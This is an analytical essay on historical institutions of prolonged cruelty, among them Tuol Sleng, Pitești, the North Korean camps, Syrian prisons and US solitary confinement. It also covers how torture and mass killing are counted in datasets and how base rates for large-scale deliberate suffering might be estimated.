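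The official purpose of the Nazi concentration camps changed from "protective custody" of political opponents to labour for the war. Even then, the need for labour conflicted with the aim of killing some prisoners. In September 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed with the justice minister that the SS would take certain convicts from ordinary prisons and work them to death. The camp system easily counts as Level 1 but never reached Level 2, because it held fewer than a million people even at its peak.

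### Tuol Sleng and Pitești

Tuol Sleng, or S-21, was the main interrogation prison of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. In 2010, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, a tribunal backed by the United Nations, convicted the prison's chairman, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch. The tribunal found that the prison had at least 12,272 victims and that the Khmer Rouge intended to execute everyone held there, according to its *Kaing Guek Eav convicted of crimes against humanity*. The prosecutors' list of inmates has about 18,000 names. Only a handful of adults are known to have survived, including a mechanic whom the guards spared because he could repair sewing machines.

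Most prisoners lived two or three months after they arrived. If the average stay was two and a half months, 12,272 victims over 41 months works out to about 750 prisoners at any one time, and 18,000 victims to about 1,100. Tuol Sleng is therefore at the threshold for Level 1. It probably meets it, because arrivals were concentrated in 1977 and 1978, when the prison was fullest. The Khmer Rouge also ran nearly 200 other security centres, which together were clearly a Level 1 event.

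The interrogators tortured prisoners to extract confessions, not only to cause pain. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Kaing Guek Eav alias Duch* describes Duch as responsible for extracting confessions and teaching interrogation techniques. From January 1978 the regime broadcast confessions by Vietnamese prisoners as propaganda, according to the ECCC's *KAING Guek Eav alias Duch, Judgement* (2010). The interrogators needed evidence of plots that mostly did not exist, so prisoners could not end the torture by telling the truth, and they would die whatever they said.

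The torture at Pitești prison was meant to change what prisoners believed. In December 1949, a group of inmates led by Eugen Țurcanu began torturing others, with guidance from the prison administration. Most of the victims were young, and many had supported the Iron Guard, a fascist movement. The torturers made them renounce their faith, families and friends, and then help torture the next group. Estimates of how many people went through this programme, at Pitești and at prisons that copied it, range from under 1,000 to about 5,000. The programme falls short of Level 1 because it lasted less than two years and probably held only a few hundred victims at a time.

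Few people doubt that the suffering at Pitești was intended, but it's less clear how senior the people behind it were. The Romanian state blamed an Iron Guard plot at a trial in 1954 and executed Țurcanu and some of his accomplices. This explanation protected the officials who had supplied the rooms, the victims and the promise of impunity. The spread of the programme to other prisons is hard to explain without support from the security police.

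### North Korea and Syria

A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that North Korea held between 80,000 and 120,000 people in four large political prison camps. Earlier estimates were as high as 200,000. The government denies that the camps exist. It has imprisoned whole families in them, sometimes three generations, for one member's offence, and has held many people with no prospect of release.

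The commission concluded that the authorities had gradually eliminated camp inmates through deliberate starvation, forced labour, executions and torture. The government refused it entry, so it relied on satellite images and testimony from former prisoners and guards. Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known former prisoner to testify, admitted in 2015 that parts of his story were wrong, including where some of the events took place. But the main findings do not depend on him, because many other witnesses described similar conditions.

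The UN Human Rights Office published the newest major report in September 2025, after more than 300 interviews with people who had left the country. It found that at least four camps were still operating and that guards in ordinary prisons had become slightly less violent. If the camps have held an average of 100,000 people for 65 years, the total is 6.5 million person-years. This is well over half the Level 2 minimum, though the camps have never held a million people at once.

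Syria's security services tortured prisoners throughout the rule of Hafez al-Assad, who seized power in 1970, and of his son Bashar, who was overthrown on 8 December 2024. Detentions increased greatly after the 2011 uprising. Amnesty International estimated in 2017 that Saydnaya prison alone held 10,000 to 20,000 people, and that the authorities had hanged between 5,000 and 13,000 there in a little over four years. According to Human Rights Watch, a military photographer who defected brought out pictures of at least 6,786 people who had died in custody. Officials had numbered the bodies, so the administration knew about these deaths.

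In *Web of Agony*, published in January 2025, the UN commission of inquiry on Syria drew on more than 2,000 testimonies and on visits to prisons opened after the government fell. It found that torture had been systematic and amounted to crimes against humanity. Its purposes included confession, punishment and intimidation. An association of former Saydnaya prisoners has estimated that officials and middlemen took about $900 million from families who hoped for news, a visit or a release. Families would pay more if they knew what was happening inside, so corrupt officials also gained from the prison's reputation.

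The number of victims is still uncertain. The Syrian Network for Human Rights estimated that about 24,000 people left the prisons when the government fell and that more than 112,000 remained missing. In August 2025 the head of Syria's new commission for missing persons estimated that 120,000 to 300,000 people had disappeared since 1970. Even the highest figure is far below a million, so this is a Level 1 event. But some individuals suffered for a very long time, such as Raghid al-Tatari, an air force pilot who spent 43 years in prison.

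### Solitary confinement in the United States

Solitary confinement usually means at least 22 hours a day alone, or nearly alone, in a cell. American prisons tried it on a large scale in the nineteenth century, when reformers in Philadelphia thought isolation would make prisoners repent. Charles Dickens, who visited their prison in 1842, thought the founders meant well but did not understand how much suffering they caused. Most states gave up the practice, but it returned in the 1980s with prisons built entirely for isolation.

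Estimates of how many people are in solitary confinement in the United States depend on the definition. A survey by prison administrators and Yale Law School found between 41,000 and 48,000 prisoners in 2021 who had been isolated for at least 15 days. In 2023 the campaign groups Solitary Watch and Unlock the Box counted more than 122,000 people, including those in local jails and those isolated for shorter periods. The UN's rules on the treatment of prisoners ban solitary confinement for more than 15 days. At Pelican Bay in California, more than 500 men had spent over ten years in isolation by 2011, and 78 had spent over twenty.

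Officials say that isolation keeps staff and other prisoners safe. Starting in 2007, Mississippi moved most of the roughly 1,000 men in one isolation unit into less restrictive housing, and serious violence in the unit fell sharply. The administrators had apparently been accepting the suffering as a by-product, since they moved the men once they thought another approach would keep people safe.

In California, by contrast, the state used suffering to put pressure on prisoners. It isolated suspected gang members indefinitely, and the surest way out was to inform on others. This pressure worked only because isolation was so unpleasant. Disciplinary isolation is also deliberate suffering, since it punishes prisoners only if they mind it. If these uses together covered at least 1,000 people for a year, as they almost certainly did, American solitary confinement counts as Level 1. Someone who counts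 only cruelty beyond what prison rules allow would disagree.

### Why the most intense cruelty was usually brief

An institution that kills its prisoners quickly has to keep finding new ones. If each prisoner survives for two and a half months, as at Tuol Sleng in Cambodia, holding a million people at a time for ten years would take 48 million prisoners, six times Cambodia's population of about 8 million. At the Gulag's average stay of two years, it would take 5 million.

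In December 1942, the SS camp administration told camp doctors that about 70,000 of 136,000 recent arrivals had died, and that at this rate the camps would never reach the size Himmler had ordered. It told the doctors to pay more attention to food and working conditions. By the SS's own figures, monthly deaths fell from 10% of prisoners that December to about 2% the following August. If prisoners left only by dying, they would survive ten months on average at a monthly death rate of 10%, and 50 months at 2%.

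Slavery shows the same trade-off across regions. The British Caribbean, where sugar work and disease killed people quickly, took in about 2.3 million Africans but had fewer than 700,000 slaves when Britain abolished slavery. The United States took in fewer than 400,000, and their descendants numbered millions. The islands could maintain their slave populations only while ships brought more captives. After Britain banned the trade in 1807, many planters took more interest in keeping slaves alive and in how many children they had.

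These differences in duration can matter more to the total than differences in severity. Tuol Sleng caused about 3,000 person-years of suffering, and the Gulag about 36 million. A day at Tuol Sleng was presumably much worse than an ordinary day in the Gulag, but it would have to be about 12,000 times worse for the total suffering to be equal.

Historians usually put the deaths at Pitești in the tens. The number was low because the torturers wanted converts and had to keep people alive to get them. Pitești therefore does not fit the explanation that intense cruelty ends because the victims die, and it shows that severe suffering can occur without a high death rate, even if the two often go together. The violence was limited partly because the torturers had no more use for it once a victim gave in, and partly because the authorities withdrew their support. The first limit would not apply to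 an actor who wanted suffering for its own sake.

### What the longest-lasting systems were for

Slavery lasted by far the longest of these institutions, and its purpose was labour. Owners also had a financial reason to keep slaves alive, because each death cost them the slave's resale value. This may be one reason American slavery could grow for decades without new captives from Africa. A Gulag commandant, by contrast, lost nothing of his own when a prisoner died and could request a replacement from Moscow.

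Labour explains the survival of the other systems less well. The North Korean camps produce coal and food, but they also hold children and the elderly, and they probably serve mainly to remove suspected opponents and frighten everyone else. Syria's prisons lasted for 54 years and produced very little. They protected one family's rule, so the family had a reason to keep them for as long as it governed. The Gulag is also hard to explain by labour, because so many of its inmates could not do heavy work. For this reason, the London Review of Books treats its survival for three decades as a political puzzle.

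If custody counts as a purpose alongside labour, all the longest-lasting cases fit the pattern, but the pattern is then not very informative, because Tuol Sleng and Pitești were also prisons. A more useful observation is that none of the long-lasting systems had suffering as its declared purpose, and all of them did something their rulers or owners would have wanted even if nobody had enjoyed the cruelty. Officials who disliked the suffering therefore had a reason to keep the system going, and those who enjoyed it had an excuse.

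This is weak evidence that terminal cruelty alone cannot sustain an institution. The sample has only eight cases, all selected for severity, and may not include a rich and secure ruler who wanted suffering for its own sake and was willing to fund it indefinitely. The pattern is also little evidence about motives within a system, since a camp could stay open for twenty years for its labour while its guards tormented people for pleasure.

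### How they ended

Foreign armies closed two of the eight institutions. Allied troops overran the last Nazi camps in 1945, and Vietnamese forces captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Both regimes had attacked the countries that defeated them, and those countries did not go to war mainly to free the prisoners. A regime equally cruel at home but less aggressive abroad might therefore have kept its camps for much longer.

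The Gulag shrank after Stalin died in March 1953. An amnesty that month freed at least 1.2 million people, covering those with sentences of up to five years, pregnant women, and mothers of young children. Most political prisoners had longer sentences and had to wait for release. Thousands of them went on strike at Norilsk that summer, and prisoners also revolted at Vorkuta and Kengir. The authorities put down the strike and the revolts by force, but the unrest probably made the camps look more expensive to keep. The government dissolved the Gulag's central administration in 1960.

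A ruler's death does not usually end these institutions. Hafez al-Assad died in 2000, and his son kept the security services. The North Korean camps have outlasted both Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il. Stalin's successors did shrink the Gulag, but they had no dynasty to protect, and some of them had lived in fear of him. A ruler's death seems to make change possible, but the outcome depends on whether the next ruler needs the same institution.

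The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. This is the one clear case in the table where victims destroyed the system that held them. Soon after a large revolt in Jamaica alarmed Parliament, Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies from 1834 and paid £20 million to compensate the owners. The United States abolished it after a civil war, and Brazil did so by law in 1888. Reform and defeat in war ended slavery for far more people than revolt did, but revolts affected when reform came.

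In Romania the authorities ended the Pitești programme themselves, and tried Țurcanu after news of it reached the West. Syria's prisons opened because rebels overthrew the government. The rebels were armed groups outside the prisons, some with foreign support, and they succeeded only after nearly fourteen years of war. People inside a prison or camp rarely have weapons, allies or accurate news, which helps explain why they seldom bring it down alone.

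Lawsuits and protests have reduced the use of solitary confinement in American prisons. About 30,000 California prisoners refused food in July 2013, and a settlement two years later ended indefinite isolation based only on gang membership. But the practice has strong defenders. After New York limited isolation to 15 consecutive days, many guards blamed the law for a rise in violence, and when they went on strike in February 2025, their demands included its repeal.

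North Korea has so far avoided all these endings. It has no independent courts, no free press and no organised opposition, and power has already passed twice within the ruling family. Its nuclear weapons also make it much less likely that a foreign army will free the prisoners in its camps.

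## Counting atrocities and torture

A forecaster can't tell from the eight institutions how common such cruelty is. That requires a list of cases compiled by a fixed rule. Some researchers have counted deaths in mass killings, and others have rated how often governments torture. Nobody has a comparable list for prolonged suffering, so forecasters have to use these data as a proxy.

### The deadliest events since 1800

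*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%.

The authors then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which make up 253 million of the total, by the type of regime responsible and by whether the perpetrators were ideological fanatics. By fanaticism they mean absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. On their count, fanatical actors caused 174 million of these deaths (69%) and totalitarian regimes caused 153 million (60%), with 138 million deaths included in both figures. Non-totalitarian authoritarian regimes caused 30%, and democracies less than 3%. Non-fanatical actors caused 40 million deaths. The authors classified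 the remaining 39 million or so as neither fanatical nor non-fanatical, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear.

The list includes only intentional mass killing, so it counts some famines and not others. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin made it worse on purpose. It excludes the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, on the grounds that delusional ideas about farming caused it. It also excludes 25–30 million famine deaths in British India, where colonial policy worsened natural droughts but was not intended to starve anyone.

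For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and Leopold's Congo, the authors also counted deaths from hunger and disease, since nineteenth-century records rarely separate these deaths from killings. They think direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts. For the twentieth century they had better data and counted only violent deaths, so the older events look somewhat larger by comparison.

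"Intentional" also covers combat. World War I is one of the ten worst events on the list, but soldiers' deaths in battle provide very little evidence about whether anyone wanted captives to suffer.

### How much the choices matter

The table shows the two shares recalculated after several changes, made one at a time. It counts the Great Leap Forward as both fanatical and totalitarian, and the Indian famines and the slave trades as neither.

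| Change | Fanatical share | Totalitarian share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 60% |
| Add the Great Leap Forward (30 million) | 72% | 65% |
| Add the famines in British India (27.5 million) | 62% | 55% |
| Add the Atlantic and Arab slave trades (30 million) | 61% | 54% |
| Add 50 million deaths to the Taiping Rebellion | 74% | 50% or 67% |

Sources disagree about the last row. Althaus and his co-authors put the Taiping death toll at over twenty million, but Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites a 2001 estimate by Cao of 70 million. How the choice of estimate affects the totalitarian share depends on whether the rebels' short-lived kingdom counts as totalitarian.

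The fanatical share stays above 60% throughout. Bringing it below half would require reclassifying about 48 million deaths. The three World War II entries together probably account for that many, so a reader who thinks the war would have happened without Nazi and Japanese ideology could reject the main finding. Combining those three entries would change the number of fanatical events in the top ten but would barely affect the shares of deaths. Adjusting for world population would bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

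The standard for calling an event fanatical matters more than any of this. For the ten worst events, the authors asked whether fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. Several causes can pass that test at once, and the authors say competition for power was present in essentially all atrocities. By the same standard, nearly 100% of the deaths might be attributed to power-seeking. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of the share of deaths that would have been avoided without fanatics.

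The authors classified the events themselves, though they say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their choices. Althaus had also named fanaticism as a source of deliberate suffering in an earlier post, and people who hold a hypothesis tend to see it confirmed in doubtful cases. A better test would be to have several historians classify the events separately, without telling them what the study was about.

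### Colonial and anti-communist killing

Some readers thought the list made fanaticism look too important. One complaint was that it is circular to select intentional killings and then find that fanatics committed most of them. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because the authors classify two of their ten worst cases, Leopold's Congo and World War I, as mainly non-fanatical. But the filter does bias the list, because it excludes deaths from neglect, and neglect is the most likely way for an indifferent government to kill people.

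A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the biggest atrocities in history, and that both happened because one side was much stronger. The commenter thought that many wars involving ideology would have been fought without it. Someone replied that a large imbalance of power can also prevent war, as in the fairly peaceful years from 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no rival. They argued that the values of whoever holds the power matter most.

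The start date of 1800 does exclude the Mongols and most of the conquest of the Americas. An earlier start might bring the fanatical share below half, though the death tolls are very uncertain and disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas. The imbalance of power explains less about prolonged suffering than the commenter suggests. Captors are always much stronger than their captives, so the imbalance can't explain why some captors torture and others don't.

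Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, takes a middle position. He models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, with hostility between groups as an additional motive. Using data for 1800–2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion is a stronger factor than ethnicity. These findings give some independent support for the importance of identity, but he assumes the territorial motive from the start.

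Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. The commenter argued that governments which saw themselves as liberal and rational had helped to cause mass murder. One of the authors replied that fanatical anti-communism caused the killings, and that Western governments had violated their own principles by supporting them. Others objected that communists can also say Stalin violated communist principles.

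The Indonesian deaths are at most 0.4% of the 253 million, so how they are classified hardly affects the overall shares. But a count by regime can hide shared responsibility. Attributing all the deaths to the Indonesian side leaves none in the figure for democracies, even though democracies helped.

### How researchers measure torture

Death tolls are a poor guide to prolonged suffering. A massacre that killed a million people, each of whom suffered for a day, would cause about 2,700 person-years of suffering. The North Korean camps, at the rough figure of 6.5 million person-years given earlier, have caused more than 2,000 times as much, with far fewer deaths. Althaus and his co-authors counted deaths because deaths are easier to measure, but they acknowledge that torture is plausibly the most relevant harm for s-risks.

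Three projects have tried to measure torture across many countries.

| Project | Years | Who decides | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 1900 to now, and earlier for many countries | Experts on each country | Systematic torture with leaders' approval |
| CIRI | 1981–2011 | Coders reading US State Department and Amnesty International reports | 50 or more cases in a year, or wording such as "widespread" |
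| Ill-Treatment and Torture (ITT) | 1995–2005 | Coders reading Amnesty International documents | Allegations of systematic torture |

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Its *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) defines torture as inflicting extreme pain on people in custody to get information or intimidate them. Read literally, this covers only instrumental cruelty and leaves out guards who torment prisoners for pleasure or because they think the prisoners deserve it, although an expert filling in the questionnaire would probably count such cases anyway.

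The experts choose one of five answers. The worst is that torture is systematic and that leaders encourage and approve it. The next is that torture is frequent and leaders may not have approved it, but aren't working to stop it. This distinction helps a forecaster separate the government's aims from those of its guards. But the scale mixes approval with frequency, so it has no obvious place for a ruler who personally orders torture a few times a year.

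Experts can disagree about what "frequent" means. V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model that estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, then produces a score for the country with a range of uncertainty (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). The model can correct for one strict expert among several lenient ones, but not for secret abuses that none of them know about.

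CIRI is named after the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. Its coders rate torture in each country as absent, occasional or frequent. The threshold for frequent torture is 50 cases, whatever the country's population. India could therefore reach it with one victim per 28 million people, while Iceland would need one per 8,000. The original series ended in 2011, and a successor called CIRIGHTS continues it.

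The ITT project records which agency Amnesty accused, such as the police or the army, and whether the victims were dissidents, ordinary criminal suspects or members of a marginalised group. It also records when a government refused Amnesty access to detainees. The project presents its data as a record of allegations, not of torture itself, which seems the right way to treat all data of this kind.

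There is no agreed figure for the share of countries that torture systematically today. ITT is too old to provide one. V-Dem's scores allow a count, but the uncertainty around a country's score can cover more than one category, so the count depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The figure for countries with any torture or other ill-treatment is clearer. In 2014, Amnesty reported documenting such treatment in at least 141 countries, more than 70% of the world's states, over the previous five years, though some of those cases were isolated.

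The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) rates the risk of torture in selected countries. Its *Index highlights* puts 18 of them at high risk for police brutality and 15 at high risk for torture in detention. OMCT doesn't cover every country, so these numbers can't show what share of countries worldwide are at high risk. A high-risk rating is also not a finding that torture is systematic.

Comparing published indices also requires checking what goes into them. Our World in Data's *Physical violence index* uses V-Dem's 2026 data and combines freedom from torture with freedom from political killings, so a government that killed fewer opponents but tortured as many people as before would get a better score. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Codebook v10* (2026) lists many datasets from other organisations that go into its own indices, and two indices can agree simply because they share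 a source.

### Has torture declined?

*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that governments have come to respect human rights more, even though the usual indicators were no better in the 2010s than 35 years earlier. In Fariss's view, monitors such as Amnesty and the US State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. A country that behaves better can therefore get the same rating as before.

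For example, a hypothetical government tortures 200 people one year, and monitors learn of 20% of them, or 40. Twenty years later it tortures 100 people, but monitors learn of 60%, or 60. Although the true number has halved, CIRI's coders would move the country from "occasional" to "frequent".

The torture section for Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001, according to Penn State's account of the research. Guatemala was in one of the worst periods of its civil war in 1981, and the war had ended by 2001, so the longer section can't simply reflect more abuse.

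Fariss estimates each country's respect for human rights in each year as a hidden quantity, θ, which affects all the indicators. For an indicator whose higher ratings mean better behaviour, the model is roughly

P(rating is k or worse) = F(αₖ − βθ),

where F turns any number into a probability, β measures how closely the indicator follows θ, and αₖ sets how good θ must be for a rating above k. If monitors become stricter, αₖ rises, and a country needs a higher θ to get the same rating. Fariss lets αₖ change from year to year for indicators based on annual human rights reports. He holds it fixed for records of genocide and other mass killings, on the assumption that researchers update these records as new evidence appears. The estimates of θ then show a clear improvement.

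Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018) that the improvement comes almost entirely from the data on mass killings. They replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser violations with random numbers, reran the model and got the same upward trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that all the indicators could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

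In a 2019 response, Fariss wrote that his critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. Coders may follow the same rules every year, but the monitors who write the reports have changed what they look for and include. He also defended treating mass killing and torture as parts of the same process of repression, and used simulations to support his model.

The experiment with random numbers is less damaging than it sounds, but it still matters for measuring torture. If a model lets the standard for torture reports move freely each year, those reports can show which countries are worse than others, but not much about the worldwide trend. The trend has to come from the indicators with a fixed standard, which measure killing. So Fariss's trend is a good guide to torture only if torture and mass killing tend to rise and fall together.

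A government that stops massacring its opponents could imprison and torture them instead, and Fariss's model would probably treat the unchanged torture ratings as a sign of stricter monitors. In *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, Moore accepts Fariss's result and adds that governments limited the most egregious abuses in response to pressure. If he is right, governments probably gave up mass killing first, and lesser abuses may have declined less or not at all. The evidence that mass killing has declined since 1980 is fairly good. For torture, Fariss has shown only that the flat ratings could hide an improvement.

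### Which way the errors go

Most errors in counting torture make the total too low. Governments hide prisons, and prisoners who die there can't testify. Many governments also avoid calling what they do torture. OMCT's *Global Torture Index* criticises states for suggesting that "no data means no torture". A coder with no reports from a closed country may rate it better than a democracy where journalists and lawyers expose every case.

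Monitoring can also change how governments torture. The political scientist Darius Rejali has argued that police who expect scrutiny switch to methods that leave no marks. Victims then find it harder to prove what happened, so part of an apparent decline in torture may reflect only a decline in visible injuries.

Enemies of a regime have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its atrocities. In December 1990, Amnesty International repeated a claim that Iraqi soldiers in Kuwait had caused the deaths of more than 300 premature babies by taking them out of incubators. The claim helped build support for the war against Iraq. Amnesty withdrew the claim the following April, after finding no reliable evidence for it. The story was easy to believe partly because Saddam Hussein's government did torture a great many people.

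Death tolls can be too high for less political reasons. In *Death by Government* (1994), Rudolph Rummel tried to count everyone murdered by governments in the twentieth century. He attributed about 39 million deaths to Soviet labour camps, more than twenty times the usual modern estimate of 1.6 million. He had to work largely from estimates made before the archives opened. Harff, a genocide scholar, reviewed the book when it was new and criticised both its data and its broad definition of government murder.

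Popular history exaggerates older cruelty too. The iron maiden, a spiked cabinet that many people associate with medieval torture, seems to come from a story published in 1793. The most famous example, in Nuremberg, was probably assembled in the nineteenth century for display. Inventions like this don't affect datasets that start in 1800 or later, but a forecaster who compares today's prisons with museum displays of medieval torture could overestimate the long-term decline in cruelty.

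### What a forecaster can take from the counts

Estimates of death tolls from large atrocities are accurate enough for rough comparisons. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900. The upper figure is two and a half times the lower one, but the death tolls of individual events differ by much more than that. We can also safely conclude that a few events caused most of the deaths, and that most governments have tortured somebody in recent decades.

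It is much less certain how many people are being tortured at any given time, or whether that number is falling. The datasets contain even less information about cruelty for its own sake. V-Dem defines torture by its practical purposes, CIRI counts cases regardless of motive, and ITT records who the victims were but not whether the perpetrators enjoyed hurting them.

None of these projects records both how many people an institution held and how long it held them, so a forecaster can't use them to count Level 1 events directly. V-Dem's worst category comes closest, because it requires systematic torture that leaders approve. But a government could qualify with 200 victims or 200,000, held for a week or for twenty years.

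## Turning past cases into a base rate

The base rate of lasting cruelty is the number of cases divided by the number of occasions on which a powerful actor could have created it. The occasions are much harder to count than the cases, because there are no records of prison camps that were never built.

At least one Level 1 system has operated in every year since the 1930s, first in the Soviet Union and later in North Korea, so the chance that one will exist somewhere in the next decade is close to 100%. The base rate is harder to estimate for Level 2 (at least a million people for at least ten years), which has only a few disputed cases, and harder still for Level 3, which has none.

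### What to divide by

The data on mass killing show how much the denominator matters. Harff's 2003 model of genocide covers 35 cases since 1955, most of them "politicides", in which a government set out to destroy a political group. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned* re-examined the model and gave the frequency of genocide in three ways.

| What counts as one trial | Approximate number of trials | Share with a new genocide |
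|---|---|---|
| A whole period of political instability, such as a civil war or a coup and its aftermath | 126 | 28% |
| One year of instability in one country | Over 1,000 | Under 3.5% |
| Any year in any country | 9,000 | 0.4% |

All three rates are correct. The 28% is the chance that a new civil war leads to genocide at some point, even if the war lasts for decades. The 3.5% applies to the coming year of that war, and the 0.4% to a country picked at random. Someone who mistook the 28% for a yearly chance would expect eight times too many genocides.

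Changing the unit can reverse the apparent effect of a cause. Hazlett found that a period of instability was more likely to include genocide if it began with a war, but that genocide was less likely in any single year if a war was going on. Periods with wars last much longer, so the risk is spread over more years.

The choice is just as open for Level 2. Suppose we count two cases since 1800, slavery in the United States and the Gulag. That is 0.9 per century over about 225 years. But we could also count state-years, where each state adds one per year. If the world has had 90 states on average since 1800 (a rough guess), there have been about 20,000 state-years, or one case per 10,000. Today's 200 or so states will add another 20,000 in the next century, so by this count we should expect two cases instead of 0.9.

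The forecast has more than doubled only because there are now more states. That seems wrong, since splitting a country in two doesn't obviously double the danger. A Level 2 system needs a million captives, and many of the newer states have fewer than ten million people.

A forecaster could also count cases by ruler. This works for the Gulag, which grew under Stalin and shrank soon after he died. But more than a dozen presidents inherited American slavery, so the forecaster would have to leave it out or count it many times.

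The reference class closest to the question contains only regimes that had both the means to detain a million people and an enemy they hated. It is also the easiest class to get wrong, because people judge how much a regime hated its enemies partly by what it did to them. A government that hated its enemies but let them go may be left out.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) describes an extreme case of a tailor-made class. Before the 2016 election, an article put Donald Trump among candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because of his polling. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends using the simplest class available or averaging over many. For Level 2, a forecaster would have to convert the rates so that they all answer the same question before averaging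 them, since a rate per ruler and a rate per century are not comparable.

Even a simple restriction, such as counting only dictatorships, can remove cases that matter. Cingranelli and Skip Mark write in FlaglerLive's *Atrocities Are Not Limited to Autocratic Countries* that their database includes atrocities in democracies. American slavery also grew under elected governments, although the slaves had no vote.

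### Powerful regimes that held back

Notorious regimes come to mind easily, so a forecaster who works from memory will make the denominator too small. Suppose that 40 regimes since 1800 had the means and a hated enemy, and that two of them built a Level 2 system. The rate is 5%. If the forecaster can think of only eight of the 40, including both offenders, it looks like 25%. (The 40 and the eight are invented.)

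The regimes people forget are mostly negative cases, in which a powerful actor could have inflicted prolonged suffering but did not. In 1945 the countries that had defeated Germany held millions of German soldiers prisoner, and many people in those countries hated Germans. The Western Allies put some of these prisoners to work, but had released nearly all of them by the end of 1948. The Soviet Union kept some in labour camps until 1956. In South Africa, the African National Congress came to power in 1994 after decades of violent white rule. The new government set up a commission that offered amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes.

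So power and a motive for revenge are not enough to make a government cruel. It is less clear what held these governments back. The Western Allies had elections and a fairly free press, and South Africa's new leaders had negotiated a settlement that they needed their opponents to keep. A dictator without such constraints might have acted differently. For a forecast about an actor whom nobody can restrain, the most useful negative cases are rulers who could have been cruel without consequences for themselves and chose not to be. These cases are also the hardest to find, because we would need to know that the ruler had considered being cruel.

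Some regimes that never reached Level 2 belong in a separate category of interrupted cases, not among the negative cases. The Nazi camps fell short in both numbers and duration, but foreign armies had destroyed the government that ran them, so the shortfall isn't evidence of restraint. Regimes that are still in power and may yet go further also belong in this category.

Genocide researchers have a list of negative cases. Harff's data include 91 periods of instability that did not lead to genocide, and these helped correct her plausible theory that genocide was more likely where the ruling elite had a strong ethnic character. When Hazlett fixed a timing problem in her data, that factor no longer predicted genocide. He suggests that many divided countries may have governments of this kind without ever experiencing genocide, which someone who studied only Rwanda and Bosnia would not notice.

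### How the reading of intent changes the Level 2 rate

The number of Level 2 cases depends on what a forecaster counts as deliberate. The last column of this table gives the chance of at least one new case in a century, assuming cases arise independently at a constant rate.

| Suffering that counts as deliberate | Level 2 cases since 1800 | Cases per century | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
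| Only punishment, and cruelty with no practical use | None | 0 | Needs another method |
| Also hunger and fear used to make people work | American slavery, the Gulag | 0.9 | 59% |
| Also hunger used to keep a population obedient | Those two, and North Korea as a whole | 1.3 | 74% |

On the narrow reading, neither the prisoners in the Gulag's special camps nor the slaves being punished at any one time numbered close to a million. Changing the reading therefore moves the estimate from one based on zero cases to a better-than-even chance, even though the facts about who suffered and for how long are the same.

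The middle row fits the earlier definition of "deliberate" best, but its 59% is only a starting point for a forecast. It comes from two cases, both of which began before 1950 and relied on forced labour. It may also be too low, since the eight institutions in the earlier table are not a complete list. By most estimates, for instance, China's labour camps under Mao held more than a million people for well over ten years. Adding them would raise the middle row to 74%.

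The rate also depends on the starting date. If we counted from 1500 and still found only two cases, it would fall to about 0.4 per century. We would probably find more, though, because the number of people enslaved across the Americas passed a million well before 1800.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

A count of zero doesn't mean that the chance is zero, and statisticians have several ways to estimate it. In the formulas below, n is the number of trials and k is the number of times the event occurred. The last two columns apply the formulas to Level 3, first with 50 centuries of organised states as the trials and then with only the two most recent, industrial centuries.

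| Method | Formula | None in 50 centuries | None in 2 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | (k + 1)/(n + 2) | 1.9% | 25% |
| Jeffreys version | (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) | 1.0% | 17% |
| Rule of three (an upper limit) | 3/n | 6% | Does not work |

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any evidence came in. Under that assumption, Bayes' theorem gives the same estimate as adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, with the event occurring in one of them. The Jeffreys version initially gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary trial in which half an event occurred.

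When no event has been observed, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate rather than a best guess. If the chance per trial is p, the chance of n trials with no event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, the threshold for a surprising record, and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. With a rate above 6% per century, 50 centuries without an event would have been less than 5% likely. For two trials, 3/n gives 150%, which is impossible. The exact limit is 78%, which rules out very little.

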